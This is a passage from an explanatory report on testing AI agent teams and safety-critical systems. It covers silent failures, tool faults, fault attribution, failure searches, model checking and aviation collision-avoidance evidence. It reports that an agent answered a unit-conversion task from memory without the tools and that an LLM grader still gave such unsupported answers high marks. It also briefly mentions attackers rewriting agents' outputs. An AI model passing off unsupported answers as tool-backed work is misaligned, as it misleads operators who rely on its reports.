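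A failure counts as silent if the team carries on with no immediate sign of trouble and then fails. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 21% were silent. A lost message usually causes a visible delay, but a message with a missing part can look normal. When the tool removed part of the evidence from a message, 76% of the resulting failures were silent.

The researchers compared a team in which all evidence passes through a verifier with one in which the worker also sends its evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision:

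| | One path | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 94.6% | 32.1% |
| Runs that failed silently | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| Share of failures that were silent | 18.6% | 51.6% |

The second path prevented about two-thirds of the failures but hardly any of the silent ones. This is direct evidence that redundancy can remove mainly the failures that operators would have noticed.

Masking also hid errors in runs that succeeded. In a smaller experiment, the team with two paths completed every task despite the faults, so an oracle that checked only the outcome would have passed every run. Yet in 97% of the runs, one of the team's agents had accepted bad evidence.

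Shared causes defeat this redundancy, as they do in the ambulance service. The researchers added a check that rejects incomplete or inconsistent evidence and asks for it again. They then let the same fault damage more and more of the deliveries, with 18 runs for each setting:

| What the fault damages | One path | One path with the check | Two paths | Two paths with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
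| The first delivery | 0 of 18 succeed | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first delivery and the replacements | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates in this study partly reflect strict rules, which counted some tasks as failed because the evidence was incomplete, even when the final answer was right. That is reasonable where someone has to justify a decision later, but a user who only wanted the right answer would not have noticed these failures.

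### When tools fail and the run still finishes

Agents also depend on tools outside the team, such as databases and search services. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such tools fail. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The experiment used single agents, but team members that use tools face the same problem.

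To choose realistic faults, the researchers collected 57,240 discussions of software problems and changes from 1,774 public projects. They injected errors, delays and wrong results in proportion to how often developers had reported them. About 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying the same tool would not help. Public reports probably overstate that share, because permanent faults are easier to report.

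The experiment covered 25 tasks, two models and three agent programs. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions: without the fault-injection software, with the software set to inject nothing, and with injected faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored each finished run from 0 to 10 five times, and the experiment used the median score.

Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, although 93% of the runs with faults still finished. Runs that did not finish scored 0, but the score also fell by 57% among runs that finished. A tester who checked only whether the agent delivered an answer would have missed most of the damage. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit error messages, so even agents that received a clear warning often gave a poor answer.

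The study found little evidence that tool faults were the main reason agents invented results. Agents gave a plausible answer with little or no support from the tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 without. In one run, the agent made every conversion in a task about units from memory. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for using the right tools.

These answers may well be correct, but nobody can tell from the answers alone. The scores have a similar weakness, because a language model awarded them and gave high marks to some unsupported answers. Iannillo and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that gives an answer no credit when tool use is very poor. By that measure, faults reduced performance by 63% instead of 58%.

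The model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion. One of the three agent programs usually reacted by making a new plan with a different tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools and answered with what they had. The differences in their scores were too uncertain to show which approach is better.

### Finding the agent at fault

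A team has to identify a failing agent before replacing it. Researchers who inject faults can check whether the team identified the right agents, because they know which ones they damaged.

MA-Mesh found all the agents that the researchers had shut down, because these stopped answering. It found 81% to 94% of those with damaged prompts and 75% to 98% of those with damaged outputs. It did worse when an attacker rewrote agents' outputs to mislead the team, identifying 56% of the affected agents in one task and 60% in another. As in conventional systems, a component that stops is easier to find than one that keeps running but gives bad answers.

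These percentages don't include false alarms, which can do as much harm as missed faults if they remove healthy agents. C+I found more of the damaged outputs than MA-Mesh did in some tests but completed fewer tasks. Lee and colleagues think C+I also rejected outputs that were still usable.

MeshHeal did count false alarms. With one pair of models, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents along with the two degraded ones, whereas comparing each agent with its neighbours isolated only the degraded ones. The test had only six agents, and the faults lasted long enough for evidence to build up. Finding a single mistake in a long run is a different problem, because the agent that makes it may be healthy before and afterwards.

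### Do the remaining failures lie in narrow regions?

There is less evidence that these teams fail severely only under rare combinations of conditions. Their failures do cluster around particular inputs and tasks. Qwen failed on the same three substances every time, and faulty tools reduced the score by 97% in a task that used live data on games but by only 19% in the unit conversions. But a single difficult substance or broken tool is enough to cause these failures.

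None of these studies searched for the smallest combination of faults that leads to severe harm. Most injected one kind of fault per run, and the tests of MA-Mesh with several faults at once used randomly chosen ones. Such a search would also need a clear definition of severe harm, because a search that rewards any failure would keep finding the common ones.

The pattern may become more like that of the ambulance service as the agents improve. Suppose that three equally good agents vote and that 5% of each agent's failures have a cause that affects all three. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, the shared cause accounts for about a sixth of the vote's failures. That share rises to about two-thirds if each agent fails on 1% of tasks, and to about 95% if each fails on 0.1%.

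## What follows when a search finds no failure?

As agents improve and failures become rarer, testers who search for failures will more often find none. The system may then be safe, or the search may have looked in the wrong place. A search for failures of the ambulance service could miss one for any of these reasons:

| Weak point of the search | How it could miss a failure |
|---|---|
| Simulator | It leaves out the record that two agents share, so nothing can corrupt it |
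| Test oracle | It counts working replicas but never checks the addresses they give |
| Disturbances | The adversary can crash replicas but cannot delay an agent |
| Starting states | Every run begins with working repair agents, so no agent has a latent fault |
| Length | The search stops before it tries the right combination |

More computing time helps only if the search stopped too early. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the service still has a critical fault. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the search could reach the fault, and a 90% chance that it would then find it. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 50% to 32%. Running the search until it finds everything within its reach would lower the chance only to 29%. Widening the search instead, so that it could reach 90% of such faults, would lower it to 16%.

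These percentages are guesses, but the tester can check one of them by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds. The rule of three doesn't help here because it requires runs sampled at random from normal operation, and an adversary chooses its runs.

### A search can exhaust one region and never enter another

Suppose the ambulance service can fail in two ways. It stops if three replicas are down, and it sends ambulances to wrong addresses if two agents update their shared record within 50 milliseconds of each other. An adversary can crash replicas and change the timing of the updates, and it earns a reward for each replica that is down.

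The adversary soon learns to crash replicas. With enough runs it finds all ten groups of three, then only repeats them. It gets no reward for moving the two updates closer together, so their timing stays random. The updates then collide in about one of 36,000 one-hour runs, so a search of 10,000 runs has a 76% chance of never producing a collision. If the oracle only counts replicas, it would pass even a run with a collision.

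The team might now add enough replicas to survive every attack the adversary can make. The next search would find no failure, but the timing fault would still be there.

*MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, from MIT News, describes a similar case in a simulated power grid. Conventional searches identified a single power line as the most vulnerable. An algorithm that looked for a variety of failures found that losing this line together with a second one could black out the whole grid.

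### Rewarding variety

A search can look for variety directly. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes INDAGO-Nexus, which extends Indago, the tool that predicts dangerous starting situations from an agent's failures during training. Indago looks only for situations with a high predicted chance of failure, while INDAGO-Nexus also scores each situation by how much it differs from those it has already selected.

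It keeps 50 situations at a time, combining and changing them over as many as 50 generations. It then selects the one with the best balance between danger and novelty and starts again. Only the selected situations go to the simulator. The table shows medians over 50 repetitions:

| Tested agent | Kinds of failure, INDAGO-Nexus | Kinds of failure, Indago | Reduction in time to the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
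| Parks a car | 7 | 5 | 18% |
| Drives along a track | 5.5 | 3 | 67% |
| Walks on two legs | 1 | 1 | 36% |

In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than Indago (10 versus 14.5) but more kinds of failure, which is usually more useful to developers.

A "kind" is a cluster of similar recordings, which may have different causes. For the walking robot, the recordings contain only its vertical movement, so two different causes of a fall could look the same. More varied situations don't guarantee more varied failures. In the driving task, the situations INDAGO-Nexus generated were slightly less varied than Indago's, but the failures it found were much more varied. Each search starts from situations in which the agent failed during training, so it may miss dangers that never appeared in training.

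### Full coverage does not limit the failure rate

Coverage measures show what a set of tests has left out. A tester might divide all situations into 1,000 cells, using factors such as the number of working replicas, load and time since the last restart, and count the cells that contain at least one test. An empty cell is a good place to test next.

Even if every cell contains a test and every test passes, failures can still be common. Suppose that 20% of the service's runs fall in one cell and 1% of those fail. A single test there has a 99% chance of passing, yet failures in that cell affect one of every 500 runs of the service. To put an upper limit on the probability of failure, the tester would also need to know how often each cell occurs and how much the situations within it vary, which coverage doesn't measure.

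### Checking every possibility

If a system is small enough, a tester can check it completely instead of sampling. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state of a model of the system, applies every possible next step, and repeats this from each new state until no new ones appear. If it reaches a state that breaks a requirement, it reports the steps that led there. Otherwise, the requirement holds for every order of events that the model allows.

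Suppose we want to know whether routine restarts, without any crashes, could stop the ambulance service. The service has five replicas, each up or down, so there are 32 configurations. A safety function allows a restart only while at least four replicas are working. If all five start up, the first restart leads to one of five configurations with one replica down, and a second leads to one of ten with two down. The safety function then blocks further restarts until a replica returns.

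The checker has now found 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 configurations. No step leads to the other 16, which are the ones in which the service has lost its majority. Restarts alone therefore can't stop the service, whatever their timing.

This proof treats the check and the restart as one step. If an agent restarts its replica a moment after the check, each replica can be working, working but cleared for a restart, or down. All 3^5 = 243 combinations of these states can occur. For example, three agents can each find five replicas working, get clearance, and then restart their replicas. The model checker would report this as a six-step path to an outage.

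The number of combinations grows quickly as the model becomes more realistic:

| What the model includes | Combinations | Time to check at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Each replica up or down | 32 | Almost none |
| Separate steps for the check and the restart | 243 | Almost none |
| A timer with 60 settings for each agent | 190 billion | 2 days |
| A possible message from each replica to every other | 2 × 10^17 | 6,300 years |

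Model checkers skip combinations that cannot occur and can treat equivalent ones as the same, but designers usually also have to simplify the model. A proof about the simplified model may not hold for the running system, which can also differ from its design, as Amazon's DNS automation did.

A correction can also be easier to make in a model than in the real system. Younas removed the race from his model by making the critical steps uninterruptible. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* explains that a real system may keep those steps separate because slow changes would otherwise hold up all the other work.

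### Checking a learned policy

A neural network takes continuous inputs such as distance and speed, so nobody can list them all. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) handles this by rounding the inputs. ACAS Xu is a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that can direct an aircraft to turn left or right. In the prototype studied, 45 small neural networks replaced a large decision table.

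Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and directions to 1.5 degrees. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the later one. If no chain of situations leads back to two aircraft that are still out of range, the rounded system is safe.

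The check usually found a dangerous chain in under a minute. The same near-collisions occurred when Bak and Tran ran the original system without rounding. In one of them, the aircraft was already flying clear of the other's path when the system turned it back into danger.

Using a finer grid, researchers proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a near-collision that also occurred in the original system.

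Random testing gave very different results. In 150 million simulated encounters between aircraft at different altitudes, Bak and Tran saw only about seven near-collisions, all when the protected aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or slower. A tester with only these results might have concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

The proof has limits too. It assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flies straight, and it checks for collisions only once a second. It also covers only the rounded system, not the original networks. Developers could close this gap by building the rounding into the real system, though this would usually make its decisions slightly worse.

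### A repair can move the failures

Suppose the ambulance team prevents simultaneous restarts with a lock that an agent must hold while it restarts a replica. The sequence that used to stop the service is now harmless. But if an agent crashes while holding the lock, no agent can restart anything. With one replica already down, two more crashes would stop the service, after about 58 hours on average. The team's first search could not have found this failure because the lock introduced it.

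Some of the earlier evidence is still valid after the repair. The lock doesn't change how often servers crash, so the team can keep its measurements of crash rates. Results that depend on how the agents interact no longer hold, so the team has to search again.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, built this repetition into their method. They warn that failures found before a repair become "stale", and that a team which has fixed all of them may become overconfident while others remain. Their program therefore alternates between two steps:

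1. It draws new versions of the policy that cope better with the current set of failures, while staying close to the original policy.
2. It draws a new set of failures that affect the new versions.

In the second step, the program chooses a set of conditions, such as the movements of nearby cars, with a probability proportional to

*p*(conditions) × exp(−shortfall),

where the shortfall measures how far the run stayed from failure and is close to zero for runs that fail. Likely failures therefore appear more often than unlikely ones, but the program doesn't settle on a single worst case. It gives the second factor little weight at first and increases it gradually, so that the early rounds explore widely.

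The researchers tried this on a model car, a tenth of full size, that had to overtake two others using a camera:

| | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs with the real model car |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 4.4% | 25% (5 runs) |
| Repaired policy | 0.6% | 5% (1 run) |

The improvement in simulation is clear. The evidence from the real car is weaker, because a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur nearly one time in five even if the repair had no effect. The original policy also failed almost six times as often in reality as in simulation. The simulator was good enough to find failures that also happened to the real car, but not to estimate how often they happen. Dawson and colleagues add that their method cannot predict a failure that the simulator leaves out, such as one caused by a loose cable or lost network data.

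Evidence can also expire without a repair. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the behaviour of AI agents can drift as their memory, software and workload change, so operators have to keep renewing the evidence. The survey classifies only 14 of its 262 papers as mainly about whether results remain valid over time, though this count measures the amount of published work and not its quality.

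### How aviation combines the evidence

No single method covers all these weaknesses, so developers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems use several. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, review the work on ACAS X and on its predecessor, TCAS:

| Evidence | What developers and researchers did | What it is trusted for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
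| Simulated encounters | Drew encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data | The average risk with and without the system | Risks missing from the model |
| Stress tests | Varied encounters by hand and searched for likely failures | Weaknesses to examine and fix | How many others remain |
| Formal analysis | Proved which instructions are safe under stated assumptions | Every case that meets the assumptions | Every case that doesn't |
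| Scripted flights | Flew 279 planned encounters | Whether the simulation matches reality, and what pilots think of the alerts | Whether the system is safe enough |
| Operational trial | Flew ACAS X across the United States for nine months | Whether the alerts are acceptable in ordinary flying | Very rare failures |
| Monitoring in service | Collect data on the instructions given to pilots | Problems that appear after deployment | Problems nobody has met yet |

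Simulation provides the main safety figure. One such estimate is that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. These figures are averages, and Bak and Tran warn that a system can score well on such measures and still cause a collision that would not have happened without it.

Formal analysis can examine individual cases, but checking the ACAS X software directly would take too long. Its decision table has at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Researchers instead identify a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows a given instruction will never have a near-collision. They can then check whether ACAS X's instructions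 keep the aircraft inside that region.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that an early proof of this kind took hundreds of hours of human work. The proof assumed that the other aircraft flew straight, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) mentions that it also relied on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time. Cleaveland and colleagues let the other aircraft manoeuvre within limits and proved that, under certain conditions, the first aircraft always has some way to avoid it. Their proof doesn't show that ACAS X will recommend that way.

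Pilots and airspace don't always match the assumptions. In 2002, the pilots of an aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, followed an air-traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues take the Washington collision as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

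Sources of evidence, like layers of protection, can share a weakness. If the model of how aircraft behave leaves out a manoeuvre, the risk estimate and any stress test that uses the same model will both miss it. Scripted flights and monitoring are valuable partly because they don't depend on that model.

Counting collisions would be too slow a check. Airliners have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was no higher than this would take 26 years without a collision. Monitoring provides evidence much sooner because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Researchers and regulators collect these reports, so they can study dangerous encounters that ended safely.

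The ambulance service could do the same by reporting every repair that begins while another replica is down, which happens far more often than an outage. The reports would also help the operator notice when an update had made the earlier tests out of date. A software team that releases a new version every week can't put each one through 15 months of repeated testing and adjustment, as was done for ACAS X.
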